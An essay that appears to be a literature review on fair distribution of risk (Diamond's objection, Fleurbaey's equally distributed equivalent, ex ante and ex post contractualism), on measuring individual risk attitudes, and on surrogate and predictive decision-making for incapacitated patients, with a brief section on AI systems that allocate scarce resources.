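Ann and Bob disagreed about treatments because one was more cautious than the other. People with the same attitude to risk can still disagree about how to distribute a danger fairly. Suppose Ann and Bob are both in danger, and an agent must choose one of three policies before a fair coin lands. Survival counts as a welfare of 1 and death as 0.

| Policy | Heads (Ann, Bob) | Tails (Ann, Bob) | Chance of survival (Ann, Bob) | Average total welfare |
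|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: Ann dies | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0%, 100% | 1 |
| B: the coin decides who dies | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 50%, 50% | 1 |
| C: both live or both die | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 50%, 50% | 1 |

Every policy causes one death on average, so someone who maximises expected total welfare is indifferent between them. Someone who wants people to have equal chances prefers B and C to A. Someone who wants people to end up equally well off prefers C, because only C gives Ann and Bob the same outcome however the coin lands. She is indifferent between A and B, since each leaves one person dead.

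### Diamond's objection to Harsanyi

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond used a choice like the one between A and B to criticise Harsanyi's theorem. If Ann and Bob count equally, it is as good for only Ann to survive as for only Bob to survive. Expected utility theory then implies that a coin toss between these outcomes is as good as either, so B is no better than A. Diamond thought B was better because it gives Ann a "fair shake", and he concluded that a group's ranking need not follow expected utility theory. Mongin and Pivato point out that statewise dominance and equal treatment of Ann and Bob already imply indifference, so a slightly weaker theory of rationality doesn't help.

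Harsanyi replied in 1975 that people who choose for society must meet ordinary standards of rationality. Amartya Sen answered that this begs the question, because Diamond's example tests whether those standards are correct. Harsanyi also appealed to a "great lottery of life", in which each person, before knowing who they would be, had the same chance of being in Ann's position. On this view, even A follows a fair lottery. But this argument could excuse almost any favouritism. An official who gave every donated kidney to his friends could say that the other patients might have been born as his friends.

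The philosopher John Broome accepts that B is fairer but keeps expected utility theory. In his view, the table should distinguish "Ann dies after a fair toss" from "Ann dies without ever having had a chance", which is a worse outcome. If the unfairness of A makes its result worse by 0.1, A is worth 0.9 in both states and B is worth 1. This removes the contradiction, but someone still has to decide how much a fair chance is worth.

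That depends on why chances matter. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012), in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, describe two explanations. On the prophylactic view, a lottery is fair because it prevents favouritism, so it adds nothing if everyone already knows that the chooser is impartial. On the distributive view, an equal chance is itself a fair share of something valuable, and Ann had that share even though it is worthless to her once she has lost.

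### Tossing the coin again

Critics of Diamond argue that valuing equal chances leads to inconsistent choices over time. Suppose the agent chooses B and the coin lands heads. If the agent now acts on the result, Ann will certainly die and Bob will certainly live, the same outcome as policy A. An agent that prefers B to A therefore seems to have a reason to toss the coin again, and again after every later toss.

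Fleurbaey reports Larry Epstein and Uzi Segal's reply that decisions can depend on the past, and that the agent should compare people's chances only at the relevant time. After one fair toss, Ann has had her chance, and fairness doesn't require another. This seems right, but it needs an account of which time is relevant. If we choose a time before anyone was born, we return to Harsanyi's lottery of life, and A becomes fair too.

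A more serious difficulty is that equal chances can make a bad result look harmless. In Fleurbaey's example, climate change will either benefit people near the poles and harm people near the equator, or do the reverse. Either way, the distribution of welfare will be much worse than it would be without climate change. But if nobody's average prospects fall, the change counts as harmless under a rule based only on prospects.

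Matthew Adler and Chris Sanchirico, in an example retold by Mongin and Pivato, compare two options for two people. The first gives one person 3 and the other 1 for certain. The second uses a coin toss to decide who gets 4 and who gets nothing. The coin toss gives them equal prospects, an expected 2 each, but the final distribution is less equal whichever way the coin lands. Adler and Sanchirico think policymakers should care about "the prospects for equity, not the equity of prospects", so they would choose the first option.

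### The equally distributed equivalent

A common way to favour equal outcomes is to apply a concave function such as the square root to each person's welfare, add up the results, and average the totals across states. Surprisingly, this method ranks C no higher than A or B. A and B score 1 in each state, and C scores 2 or 0, so all three average 1.

The method can also override people's preferences when they would all fare equally well. Suppose Ann and Bob can both have 4.5 for certain, or both get 9 if a coin lands heads and 1 if it lands tails. Their welfare scale already allows for their attitudes to risk, so both prefer the gamble, which averages 5. The square-root method scores the sure option at about 4.24 and the gamble at 4, so it ranks the sure option higher, contrary to both their preferences.

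Fleurbaey's criterion, published in 2010, avoids both problems. For each state, it finds the equally distributed equivalent (EDE), the level of welfare that would be just as good as the actual distribution if everyone had it:

EDE = φ⁻¹[(φ(u₁) + … + φ(uₙ))/n]

Here u₁ is the first person's welfare, φ is a concave function that expresses aversion to inequality, and φ⁻¹ is its inverse. A policy's value is the average of its EDEs across states. If φ is the square root, an outcome with one survivor has an EDE of [(√0 + √1)/2]² = 0.25. A and B therefore have a value of 0.25, and C has a value of ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5. The shared gamble between 9 and 1 is also acceptable under this criterion and has a value of 5.

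Fleurbaey derives this criterion from statewise dominance and two limited forms of respect for unanimity, one for cases with no risk and one for cases where everyone is equally well off in every state. He first replaces the distribution in each state with an equal distribution that is just as good. Statewise dominance implies that the resulting policy is as good as the original. Everyone now faces the same gamble, so we should rank it as each of them would, by its expected welfare.

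Many people would hesitate to choose C because it is the only policy that could kill both Ann and Bob. Fleurbaey thinks this reaction comes from a worry that a catastrophe would endanger later generations, but his calculation is supposed to include them already. C also offers a 50% chance that nobody dies, whereas under B someone is certain to die. If Ann and Bob faced independent risks, the chance that nobody dies would be 25% and the policy would be worth 0.375.

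The preference for C over B becomes very weak in a large population. Suppose Ann and Bob are the only people in danger in a group of n, and everyone else has a welfare of 1. With the square root, C is better than B by 1/n². In a group of ten, C has a value of 0.82 and B has a value of 0.81. In a group of a million, the difference is one trillionth.

The welfare of people who face no risk can also change what the criterion allows others to do. Suppose Ann and Bob each have a welfare of 4, and Ann can take a gamble with an even chance of 1 or 7.5. The gamble raises her expected welfare to 4.25 and doesn't affect Bob, but it lowers the value of the policy from 4 to about 3.93 because it creates inequality between them. If Bob had 0.5 instead of 4, the criterion would let Ann take the gamble. It is hard to see why her choice should depend on his welfare in this way.

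Fleurbaey proves that this problem is difficult to avoid. If a rule satisfies statewise dominance and approves every risk that is good for those who share it equally and affects nobody else, it must rank policies by a weighted sum of expected welfare, and so has no concern for inequality. He calls this a serious challenge, but replies that worrying about unaffected people is sometimes sensible. For example, a society might want to avoid risks that could leave future generations worse off than past ones. His reply is more convincing for generations than for two strangers making separate investments.

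### Choosing as you would with full information

Ex ante Pareto often favours risky policies that leave somebody badly off. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve argue against it with the case of Adam and Bill, two ten-year-olds who will soon go blind. A stranger, Teresa, can give both children the same one of two medicines. The first leaves each child with a considerable visual impairment, worth 0.8. The second preserves one child's excellent sight, worth 1, and leaves the other child with a severe impairment, worth 0.65. Each child has a 50% chance of keeping excellent sight, so the second medicine has an expected value of 0.825 for each.

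Teresa could tell each child that she chose the risky medicine for his sake. But if she knew that Bill would be the unlucky one, and she gave enough priority to the worse off, she would choose the equal medicine. She couldn't defend the risky one by saying that Bill's guardian had approved it, because the guardian didn't know Bill would be unlucky. She would also choose the equal medicine if she knew that Adam would be unlucky. So she already knows what she would choose with full information, and Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve think she should choose it now.

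Someone who simply adds up welfare can accept this reasoning and still choose the risky medicine, because its total is 1.65 in either state and the equal medicine's is 1.6. Even Fleurbaey's criterion with the square root ranks the risky medicine higher, at about 0.816 against 0.8. The argument therefore works against ex ante Pareto only for people with a stronger aversion to inequality than the square root reflects. It also doesn't apply to a choice between A and C, because with full information Teresa would prefer C if the coin landed heads and A if it landed tails.

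If fair chances matter in themselves, the description of each outcome should include whether people had a fair chance. Teresa must then ask whether two considerable impairments are better than one severe impairment decided by a fair lottery. She still makes the choice she would make with full information, but that choice may now be the risky medicine.

The argument also depends on Teresa controlling the medicines herself rather than acting as anyone's agent. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve accept that if both people have asked an agent to promote their expected interests, the agent may have good reason to do what both prefer. They apply this to the US Preventive Services Task Force, which in 2009 advised against routine mammograms for women aged 40 to 49 because the expected harms to each woman modestly outweighed the benefits. As an adviser, the Task Force should not recommend a test that is against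 the expected interests of the woman taking it. As a public body, it may also have reason to fund improvements that would make screening worthwhile, even if doing so made every woman's overall prospects slightly worse.

### Adding each person's attitude to risk

Fleurbaey's criterion uses one scale for comparing people and for measuring how much they like a gamble. Fleurbaey and Zuber (2016), in *Fair management of social risk*, separate the two, so that a cautious person doesn't gain or lose priority when nothing is at risk. Suppose Ann and Bob get 16 and 4 if a coin lands heads, and 4 and 0 if it lands tails. Ann's utility is now the square root of her welfare, and Bob is risk neutral. The method has three steps:

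1. Find the EDE in each state. With the square root as φ, these are 9 and 1.
2. Find each person's certainty equivalent for a gamble between those amounts. Ann's is 4 and Bob's is 5.
3. Evaluate these certainty equivalents as though they were a sure distribution. Their EDE is about 4.49, so the policy is better than a sure 4.4 for each.

The method uses everyone's risk attitudes, but it applies them to a shared gamble that neither Ann nor Bob faces. It can also lead to inconsistent plans. Fleurbaey and Zuber describe a case where the group prefers one policy now but would prefer the other after a test, whatever the test showed.

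Requiring the group to follow expected utility theory prevents this. But if risk attitudes must not affect the ranking of sure distributions, and some other conditions hold, the group must then give absolute priority to the worst-off person and use the risk attitude of its most cautious member. In the example, the worst-off person gets 4 or 0, a gamble Ann values at only 1. One extremely cautious person among a million would determine the risk attitude used for everyone. Fleurbaey and Zuber avoid this result by weakening their unanimity condition. This lets the group add up everyone's utilities for the shared gamble but doesn't specify how to weight them.

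The method still treats A and B as equally good, because replacing each outcome with an equal one discards information about who had a chance. Fleurbaey and Zuber leave the question of fair chances open.

### A vaccine that is good for everyone in advance

Contractualists usually compare people's complaints one at a time instead of adding them together. They disagree about whether a person's complaint should depend on their prospects or on what eventually happens to them. Rüger illustrates the dispute with a case from Frick's *Contractualism and social risk* (2015) about protecting a million children from a disease.

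Suppose a million children will die unless a government vaccinates them, and it can produce only one of two vaccines. Vaccine 1 will save every child but leave each with a permanent limp. Vaccine 2 will protect 999,000 children completely and fail for the other 1,000, who will die and whom nobody can identify beforehand. If a 0.1% risk of death is better for a child than a certain limp, vaccine 2 gives every child better prospects.

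Ex ante contractualists, including Frick and Aaron James, judge a policy by each person's prospects. The strongest complaint against vaccine 2 is then a 0.1% risk of death, which is weaker than the complaint against a guaranteed limp. According to *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, Frick divides mass vaccination into individual gambles. A parent with one child could reasonably choose vaccine 2, and on this view there is no reason for the answer to change when a million parents face the same choice.

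Ex post contractualists consider the losses that someone will actually suffer. A thousand children will die if the government chooses vaccine 2, and each has a far stronger complaint than a child with a limp. But similar reasoning would forbid much of ordinary life. A large road network is certain to kill some people, while most of its users gain only convenience.

On the ex ante view, whether a policy is permissible can depend on whether anyone knows who it will harm. Suppose a cheap blood test could identify the 1,000 children. After the test, an ex ante contractualist would have to reject vaccine 2 because it would mean certain death for particular children, even though it would kill the same children as before. A government that wanted to use vaccine 2 would therefore have a reason not to run the test. In *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, Suikkanen objects that ex ante views make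 irrelevant information about identity morally significant. Rüger rejects Frick's argument for giving priority to identified people and recommends an amended ex post view.

Even without the test, we can describe the children in different ways. Each named child has a 0.1% risk of death, but "the youngest child for whom the vaccine fails" is certain to die. *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* argues that the principle is incompletely defined and explores two ways to complete it. On the more promising one, ex ante Pareto recommends a policy only if it is better for everyone under every suitable description. If these descriptions count as suitable, the principle no longer recommends vaccine 2.

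The two views also differ on whether to help a few people at high risk or many people at low risk. Suppose one programme cuts ten people's risk of death from 60% to 10%, saving five lives on average. Another cuts a million people's risk from 2 in 100,000 to 1 in 100,000, saving ten on average. The ex ante view favours the first programme, because each of the ten has a much stronger claim than anyone in the million. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, finds that this view fits our intuitions in many such cases but perhaps not all. Adler and Sanchirico note that judging by outcomes typically directs more money to dangers such as terrorism and pandemics, which threaten everyone slightly but devastate the few people they strike.

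The ex ante view also has difficulty explaining compensation. If a risky practice was justifiable to everyone in advance, it is unclear why its victims should be compensated afterwards. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that ex ante contractualism can't explain why they should.

### Combining the two concerns

Thibault Gajdos and Eric Maurin proposed a weighted average of a rule for prospects and a rule for outcomes. Applied to Ann and Bob's chances of survival, the square-root EDE is 0.25 for A and 0.5 each for B and C. Applied to outcomes, it is 0.25 each for A and B and 0.5 for C. With equal weights, A is worth 0.25, B is worth 0.375 and C is worth 0.5. This ranking agrees with Diamond's intuition about A and B and places C above both.

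Fleurbaey objects that such averages combine the faults of both rules. In Adler and Sanchirico's case, if prospects get nine tenths of the weight, the toss for 4 or nothing is worth 1.9 and the sure division of 3 and 1 is worth about 1.87. The rule therefore ranks the toss higher, even though its test for outcomes ranks the result below the sure division whichever way the coin lands.

Including fair chances in the outcomes, as Broome suggests, avoids this fault. Bardier, Fleurbaey and Zuber (2022), in *Accounting for Ex Ante Fairness in Ex Post Welfare Assessment*, also try to include fair chances when assessing outcomes. Among contractualists, Suikkanen proposes counting both the harms people suffer and the risks they live under. This seems the most promising approach for the vaccine, because it matters both that a child who dies has lost more than a child with a limp and that every child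 faced the same small risk. Ralph Keeney and Robert Winkler had earlier added a separate term for avoiding catastrophes, which could put C below B if large enough.

### When an AI system does the allocating

An AI system can end up choosing policy A without its designers noticing. Suppose it must assign the last intensive-care bed to one of two patients with equal claims. If it breaks ties by record number, one patient has no chance, and the same patient will lose whenever the tie recurs. A random draw gives both a chance without reducing expected welfare. It also prevents favouritism when the system's scores differ so little that the difference could be noise or bias. The system should record the draw. Losing should not be grounds for a new draw, but new evidence about the patients' needs could justify a different decision.

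Spreading a risk across users is harder. If a million people depend on one medical model, its errors may harm many of them at once, as in C. If they depend on several models that fail independently, it is more likely that somebody will be harmed but less likely that everyone will be. Fleurbaey's criterion favours the single model if the expected harm is the same, but in a large population it may do so only slightly. Hospitals that could treat a few victims may be unable to treat thousands at once, so the single model would often cause more harm on average. That would be a much stronger reason to use several models than the criterion's slight preference would be to use one.

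Detailed data about users also makes the choice between judging policies by prospects and judging them by outcomes more important. If a system can predict who will lose from a policy, an equal risk becomes a known loss for particular people. Designers who judge policies only by people's prospects can keep a policy acceptable by not predicting who will lose. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's argument implies that designers should reject the policy even without that prediction if they already know they would reject it whoever turned out to lose.

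## How much risk attitudes differ and how well they can be measured

An agent can follow someone's risk attitude only if it can find out what that attitude is. Deferring to each person is also useful only if attitudes differ between people and those differences last. If everybody had the same attitude, one setting would suit them all, and if attitudes changed from week to week, last month's answers would be a poor guide. A designer who prefers a collective attitude needs to know how attitudes vary across the population, but doesn't need an accurate score for each person.

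### The price list

Holt and Laury (2002), in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, asked people to choose ten times between two options. Option A pays $2.00 or $1.60, and option B pays $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher payment is the same for both options and rises in steps of ten percentage points, from 10% in the first choice to 100% in the tenth. Option B has the higher average payment from the fifth choice onwards, so a risk-neutral person chooses A four times and then switches to B. People who switch later are risk averse, and people who switch earlier are risk seeking. The experimenters pick one of the ten choices at random and pay out the chosen option, which gives participants a reason to take every choice seriously.

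The main sessions involved 175 students and staff at three American universities. They all also answered the same list with payments 20 times as large. About half answered both a version in which these larger payments were real and one in which they were imaginary, and the rest answered only one.

| Payments | Risk seeking | Risk neutral | Risk averse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real, up to $3.85 | 8% | 26% | 66% |
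| Imaginary, up to $77 | 15% | 29% | 56% |
| Real, up to $77 | 6% | 13% | 81% |

When Holt and Laury raised the real payments to 90 times the original level, 6 of 18 people avoided the risky option until it was certain to pay the larger sum. Raising imaginary payments had little effect. Of the 93 people who answered the $77 list with both real and imaginary payments, 44 were more cautious with real money and 7 were less cautious. An AI assistant that asks its user to imagine a large gamble may therefore overestimate how much risk that user would take with real money.

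The economist Hans Binswanger had found a similar pattern in a 1980 field experiment with low-income farmers in rural India. Holt and Laury report that most of the farmers were clearly risk averse, and that they became more so as the payoffs grew. The farmers were typically cautious enough that they would have made at least five safe choices on Holt and Laury's list.

*Pay Few Subjects but Pay Them Well* cites several later experiments in which larger payments again made people more cautious on Holt and Laury's list. But the effect may depend on the test used. In *Measuring Risk Aversion Model Independently*, multiplying the stakes by five increased risk aversion on that list but not on another test. The two tests also differed considerably in which people they classed as more cautious.

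Even perfectly consistent answers are compatible with a wide range of risk attitudes. Suppose a person's utility for winnings of x is x^(1−γ), where γ is her relative risk aversion. If she makes six safe choices, γ is between 0.41 and 0.68. She could then value Thoma's 50% chance of £300 at anything from about £34 to £93.

The list also can't separate the two reasons for refusing a gamble. Someone with square-root utility makes six safe choices, and so does someone who values every dollar equally but has Buchak's risk function r(p) = p². They can still disagree about other gambles.

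### Differences between people and between countries

*Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk, Becker and colleagues, 2018) introduced the Global Preference Survey, the largest international comparison of risk attitudes. In 2012 the polling company Gallup surveyed representative samples in 76 countries, about 80,000 people in total.

The survey measured willingness to take risks in two ways. People first imagined choosing between a sure payment and an even chance of a fixed sum or nothing. The next sure payment was higher if they took the gamble and lower if they refused it. Five such questions place a person's certainty equivalent in one of 32 ranges. People also answered "In general, how willing are you to take risks?" on a scale from 0 to 10. The researchers gave the imagined choices a weight of 47% and the self-rating 53%, because this combination best predicted choices for real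 money in an earlier study.

Differences between countries accounted for only 9% of the variation in willingness to take risks. The rest was between people in the same country, although some of that was measurement error. If people's scores would correlate at 0.5 to 0.6 when they took the survey twice, which the researchers consider typical for such questions, the countries' share of the real variation rises to between 15% and 18%. Average willingness to take risks was about a third of a standard deviation above the world mean in sub-Saharan Africa and about a tenth below it in Europe. Despite these differences, a person's nationality is a poor predictor of their own risk attitude.

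Sex, age and cognitive ability are also weak guides:

- Women were less willing to take risks than men by about 0.17 standard deviations, after allowing for country, age and ability. The difference went in this direction in 95% of countries. But if scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen woman will still be more willing to take risks than a similar man about 45% of the time.
- Older people were more cautious. The researchers' estimates imply a gap of nearly 0.6 standard deviations between people aged 20 and 70. A single survey can't reveal whether people become more cautious as they age or whether older generations always were.
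- People who rated themselves as good at maths, which the researchers used as a rough indicator of cognitive ability, were more willing to take risks. Five extra points on the 11-point scale went with an increase of about 0.23 standard deviations.

Clatterbuck and colleagues list several arrangements, one of which would give each user the risk attitude common in her demographic group. The survey suggests this would achieve very little. Country, sex, age and maths ability together account for 17% of the variation in people's scores, so an agent that estimated scores from all four would still make errors about 91% as large as if it had assigned everyone the world average.

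### What the general question predicts

Much of the case for simply asking people about their risk attitudes comes from a 2011 study by Thomas Dohmen and colleagues. Falk and colleagues report that answers to the general question predicted the risks that people in a representative sample took in everyday life. A later study by Ferdinand Vieider and colleagues found that the question also predicted the choices students in several countries made with real money at stake. In the Global Preference Survey, people with higher risk-taking scores were more likely to be self-employed and to smoke.

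Newer evidence suggests that a general attitude to risk may matter less than these results imply. Asp, Abed and Millroth (2026), in *General risk preference comes up short when predicting risk-taking frequency*, asked 760 people how often they took various everyday risks. A general measure of risk preference predicted the answers on its own but probably added nothing once the researchers included other traits. Impulsivity was the strongest predictor, followed by sensation seeking and then by attitudes to health risks and social risks specifically.

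An agent that learns from what its user does may end up deferring to her lapses of self-control. If she drinks or spends too much on impulse, her behaviour doesn't express a considered view about how much risk is worth taking.

### When methods disagree

Different tests of risk attitude often give different results for the same person, which would be surprising if risk attitude were a single trait. In *The risk elicitation puzzle* (2017), Pedroni, Frey and colleagues gave 1,507 adults six tests with real payments, including a version of Holt and Laury's list and a game in which players earn money by pumping up a simulated balloon but lose it if the balloon bursts. The share of people who counted as risk seeking ranged from 0% in the balloon game to 79% in a card game. Only 13% of participants fell on the same side of risk neutrality in all six tests, compared with about 9% expected by chance.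 People who took more risks than others in one test tended to do so in the rest, but the correlations were only between 0.06 and 0.34.

Small changes to a question can also reverse whether people appear risk seeking or risk averse. Holt and Laury describe an experiment by Steven Kachelmeier and Mohamed Shehata in which people asked high prices to sell gambles they owned, which implied that they were risk seeking. But they offered low prices to buy gambles, which implied that they were risk averse.

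These results are a particular problem for anyone who wants to use a population's average risk attitude. Testing more people gives a more precise average for a given test, but doesn't help decide between a test on which nobody is risk seeking and one on which most people are.

Self-reports of risk attitudes are more consistent than behavioural tests such as games and gambles. Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, compared 39 measures in the same 1,507 people. The average correlation was 0.20 between self-reported attitudes, 0.08 between behavioural tests, and 0.06 between a self-report and a behavioural test. They still found a general factor, R, common to the self-reports and to reports of real activities such as smoking. Seven narrower factors covered health, money, recreation, impulsivity, traffic, work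 and choices between gambles. When a smaller group repeated the tests after six months, their two sets of R scores had a correlation of 0.85, according to *Brain–Behavior Associations for Risk Taking Depend on the Measures Used*.

People seem to have a lasting general tendency to take or avoid risks, but it doesn't determine what they will do in each area of life, so a cautious investor may drive recklessly. Choices between gambles, which most resemble the prospects of decision theory, reflect a separate factor and are weak evidence of the general tendency.

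### How much of the disagreement is noise

Defenders of a single underlying attitude can reply that two inaccurate tests of the same thing will disagree. The size of this effect depends on each test's reliability, the share of the variation in its scores that isn't random error. The correlation we should expect to observe is:

Observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

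The best figures come from Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), whose *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* combined data on 358 measures from 579,114 people. Average reliability was 0.61 for self-reported attitudes and 0.25 for behavioural tests. The average correlation between a self-report measure and a behavioural test was about 0.1 or less.

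If self-reports (reliability 0.61) and behavioural tests (reliability 0.25) measured exactly the same attitude, their correlation should be about √(0.61 × 0.25) = 0.39. The observed correlation of 0.1 implies a true correlation of only about 0.26, so noise can't explain most of this disagreement. Noise may explain much more of the disagreement among behavioural tests, because their average correlation with each other was 0.20, which implies a true correlation of about 0.8.

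Pedroni and colleagues, however, found that correcting for measurement error made little difference to their results. This may be because their tests were more varied. They included the balloon and card games, whereas the behavioural tests that Bagaïni and colleagues analysed were mostly about money.

Bagaïni and colleagues also doubt that noise is the main reason measures agree so weakly. In their data, reliability explained less than 1% of the variation in how closely measures agreed, compared with 11.2% for whether two measures concerned the same area of life and 7.5% for whether they were of the same type. But this analysis only addresses why some pairs of measures agree more than others, so noise could still be weakening all the correlations.

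### How wrong an agent could be

We can use these reliabilities to estimate how accurately an agent could judge one person's risk attitude from their score. The table assumes that true attitudes and measurement errors both follow bell curves, and that the agent makes the best possible use of the score. The third column compares the agent's typical error with the error from assuming that everyone is average. The last column gives the chance that the agent will mistake a more cautious than average person for a bolder than average one, or the reverse.

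| Evidence about the person | Reliability | Remaining error | Chance of placing her on the wrong side of average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100% | 50% |
| One behavioural test | 0.25 | 87% | 33% |
| One self-report measure | 0.61 | 62% | 21% |
| The general factor from Frey and colleagues' tests | 0.85 | 39% | 13% |

A single set of gambles is therefore hardly better than no information. A self-report is more useful, and longer questionnaires are better still, but the result in the last row required a day of testing. These figures are optimistic because they only describe how well a test measures the attitude it is designed for. If the true correlation between self-reports and gambles is 0.26, then even a perfect measure of one would leave about 97% of the uncertainty about the other. This is as much a problem for an agent that infers attitudes from past choices with a language model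 as for one that relies on the kind of questionnaire investment firms use.

The likely errors are large enough to change decisions. When Holt and Laury's participants repeated the original list later in the same session, about half changed their number of safe choices, though few changed it by more than one. Suppose an agent knows that its user would make six safe choices, give or take one. She might value the 50% chance of £300 at anywhere from almost nothing to £133, so the agent can't tell whether she would prefer the gamble to a sure £100.

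VoxEU's *Risk attitudes are context specific* advises researchers to measure attitudes with questions as similar as possible to the decision they are studying, and to compare at least two methods. An agent has even more reason to follow this advice when the options are close. Thoma's patient, who faces either a sure loss of 2 years or a 10% chance of losing 18, switches from the gamble to the sure loss when the exponent in her risk function rises above about 1.12. If she values every dollar equally, four safe choices on the price list are compatible with any exponent from 0.88 to 1.16. An agent using the list would therefore classify her as risk neutral but could not tell which treatment she wants. If it can describe both treatments to her, it would learn more by asking which one she prefers.

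## How people choose for others: surrogates and experiments

When a patient is in a coma or has advanced dementia and cannot say which treatment she prefers, a surrogate, usually a relative, must choose for her. Law and medicine use two standards for this choice. Under substituted judgment, the surrogate should choose what the patient would have chosen. Under the best-interests standard, the surrogate should choose what is good for her.

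*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) explains that surrogates in the United States are supposed to use substituted judgment. If the patient hasn't appointed anyone, most states select a surrogate from a fixed ranking of relatives. Under the American Medical Association's code of ethics, surrogates should also use substituted judgment first, and best interests when nobody can tell what the patient would have wanted. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 requires a decision in the person's best interests, but the decision-maker must consider that person's wishes, feelings, beliefs and values.

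Suppose Thoma's patient is unconscious, and her family knows that she would accept a sure loss of 2 years to avoid a 10% chance of losing 18. Substituted judgment then requires Treatment 1, the sure loss. If they knew she was risk neutral, it would require Treatment 2, the 10% chance.

Under the best-interests standard, the answer depends on what the patient's interests are. A surrogate who measures them by average life-years will choose Treatment 2 whatever the patient's risk attitude. A surrogate who agrees with Buchak that a person's risk attitude helps determine which gambles are good for her will choose Treatment 1, so the two standards agree. The English Act is compatible with both views, because it makes the patient's values relevant without specifying how much average life they can outweigh.

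### How often surrogates are right

In 2006, Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler reviewed 16 studies that tested surrogates with hypothetical cases. Patients said whether they would want treatments such as ventilation or resuscitation if they could no longer decide, for example after a stroke that left them in a coma. Their surrogates separately guessed the patients' answers. Across 151 scenarios and 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs, the surrogates were right about 68% of the time. Surrogates picked by patients did no better than those the law would have assigned, and in several studies doctors did worse. Shalowitz and colleagues suspect that surrogates are less accurate in real emergencies, when they are under stress and have to absorb complicated medical facts.

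Later figures are similar. In the studies that *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* reviews, the median agreement was 71%, with a range of 33% to 100%. The evidence on whether talking beforehand helps is mixed. The 2006 review found no benefit, and *I Wish I Knew* describes research on couples in which planning ahead didn't predict accuracy either. But the dementia review includes a study of 50 pairs in which earlier discussion was associated with much higher accuracy, and another in which surrogates did better after listening to the patient discuss her values.

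An accuracy of 70% can also look better than it is. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* describes 200 pairs who considered treatments for a stroke, for which the usual treatment was a clot-dissolving drug. The last column of the table shows how often someone would have been right by giving the majority's answer for every patient.

| Choice | Surrogates right | Majority answer right |
|---|---|---|
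| The drug or no treatment | 96% | 97.5% |
| A procedure to remove the clot or the drug | 87% | 90.5% |
| A standard randomised trial or the drug | 74% | 78.5% |
| A trial with an adaptive design or the drug | 49% | 58% |

The surrogates did worse than the majority answer every time. They seem to have known roughly what most people want but very little about how their own relative differed. This is a serious problem for substituted judgment, which is supposed to follow the individual's own wishes.

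Surrogates may also find it hard to put their own attitudes aside. In *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults*, people believed they should respect their partner's wishes but could not entirely ignore their own. The researchers suggest that some apparent errors come from differences in risk preferences between partners, not only from misjudging what the other person wants. Other surrogates don't try to choose as the patient would. According to *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate*, most US doctors in a national survey thought surrogates should put the patient's wishes first, but 78% of surrogates in another study focused more on the patient's well-being.

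### Predicting a patient's wishes from data

Shalowitz and colleagues proposed a statistical remedy, now usually called a patient preference predictor. A doctor would enter the patient's condition and characteristics into a computer to find out what similar people want. If 90% of similar people would refuse antibiotics for pneumonia in advanced Alzheimer's disease, that would be strong evidence that this patient would refuse them too.

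Their first version used no personal information. It predicted that a patient would want life-saving treatment if there was at least a 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and would otherwise refuse it. On the scenarios with suitable data, this single rule for all patients was right 78.5% of the time, while surrogates who knew the patient were right 78.4% of the time. Both figures are probably high because these scenarios were easier than most.

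The 1% threshold implies a particular attitude to risk, namely that a patient would accept a 99% chance of surviving in a state that most Americans consider no better than death in return for a 1% chance of recovery. The researchers based the threshold on surveys, so the rule applies an attitude that is common in the population to everyone. If someone would want treatment only with at least a 20% chance of recovery, the rule would wrongly predict that she wants it whenever her chances were between 1% and 20%. Adding personal characteristics helps only if they predict such differences, and country, sex and age predicted risk attitudes poorly in the Global Preference Survey. Religion and previous illness may be better guides to treatment preferences.

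In 2024 Brian Earp, Sebastian Porsdam Mann and colleagues proposed a personalised predictor, a language model trained on the patient's own writings and other records. This would answer the complaint that statistical predictors treat patients only as members of a group. The researchers argued for building such a model but did not test one on patients. In a convincing test, the model would have to do better than guessing the majority answer on questions that divide patients. The test should also score choices between safe and risky treatments separately, because a model could learn that someone dreads dementia without learning how much risk she would accept to avoid it.

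*Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 experienced surrogates, of whom 21 supported using a predictor. The other five wouldn't use one because they had based their decisions on the patient's best interests. Surrogates commonly worried that hospitals might use predictors to deny expensive care and that predictions might be biased against minorities. The concern about bias applies directly to the 1% rule, since its designers acknowledged that some cultural and religious groups want different care at the end of life. Many surrogates also thought that they, not the patient's preferences, should determine how the decision is made.

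A hospital could avoid some of this conflict by giving the prediction to the surrogate as advice. But people may not act on better information. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study in which patients' stated preferences for care matched the orders in their medical records only 30.2% of the time.

### Choosing for oneself and for others

Participants in surrogate studies mostly make predictions. In other experiments, psychologists and economists have asked people to choose between safe and risky options, either for themselves or for someone else. Evan Polman and Kaiyang Wu combined many of these experiments in a meta-analysis, *Decision making for others involving risk* (2020). Some of the experiments found that people took more risk for others, some found that they took less, and some found no difference. In *(Almost) No Evidence of Self–Other Differences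 in Risk Preferences and Cognitive Processing*, Mayiwar (2025) summarises this and another recent meta-analysis as showing that the average difference is very small or absent. Mayiwar also reports that Polman and Wu found larger differences in realistic scenarios than in abstract lotteries.

*Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* also found little relationship between people's predictions of what others would choose and what they chose for them. This makes the 68% figure harder to rely on, because it measures predictions. A relative who correctly predicts that a patient would take a gamble may still refuse it on her behalf.

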